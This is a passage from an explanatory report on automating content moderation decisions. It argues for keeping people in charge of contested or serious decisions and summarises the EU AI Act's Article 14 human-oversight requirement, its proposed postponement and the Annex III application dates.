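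These results are good reasons to let machines handle common cases under settled rules, but weaker reasons to automate decisions that meet the four conditions. Those decisions may have no agreed answer against which to measure accuracy, or a single mistake may do serious harm. Even when a fast response is needed, a machine can temporarily hide a suspected threat within seconds and leave the decision about a permanent ban to a person.

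Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to override or stop the system and remain aware of automation bias. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists Article 14 among the rules the Commission proposed to postpone. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and law enforcement, the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027, according to AKOS's *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. Annex III does not list ordinary content moderation.
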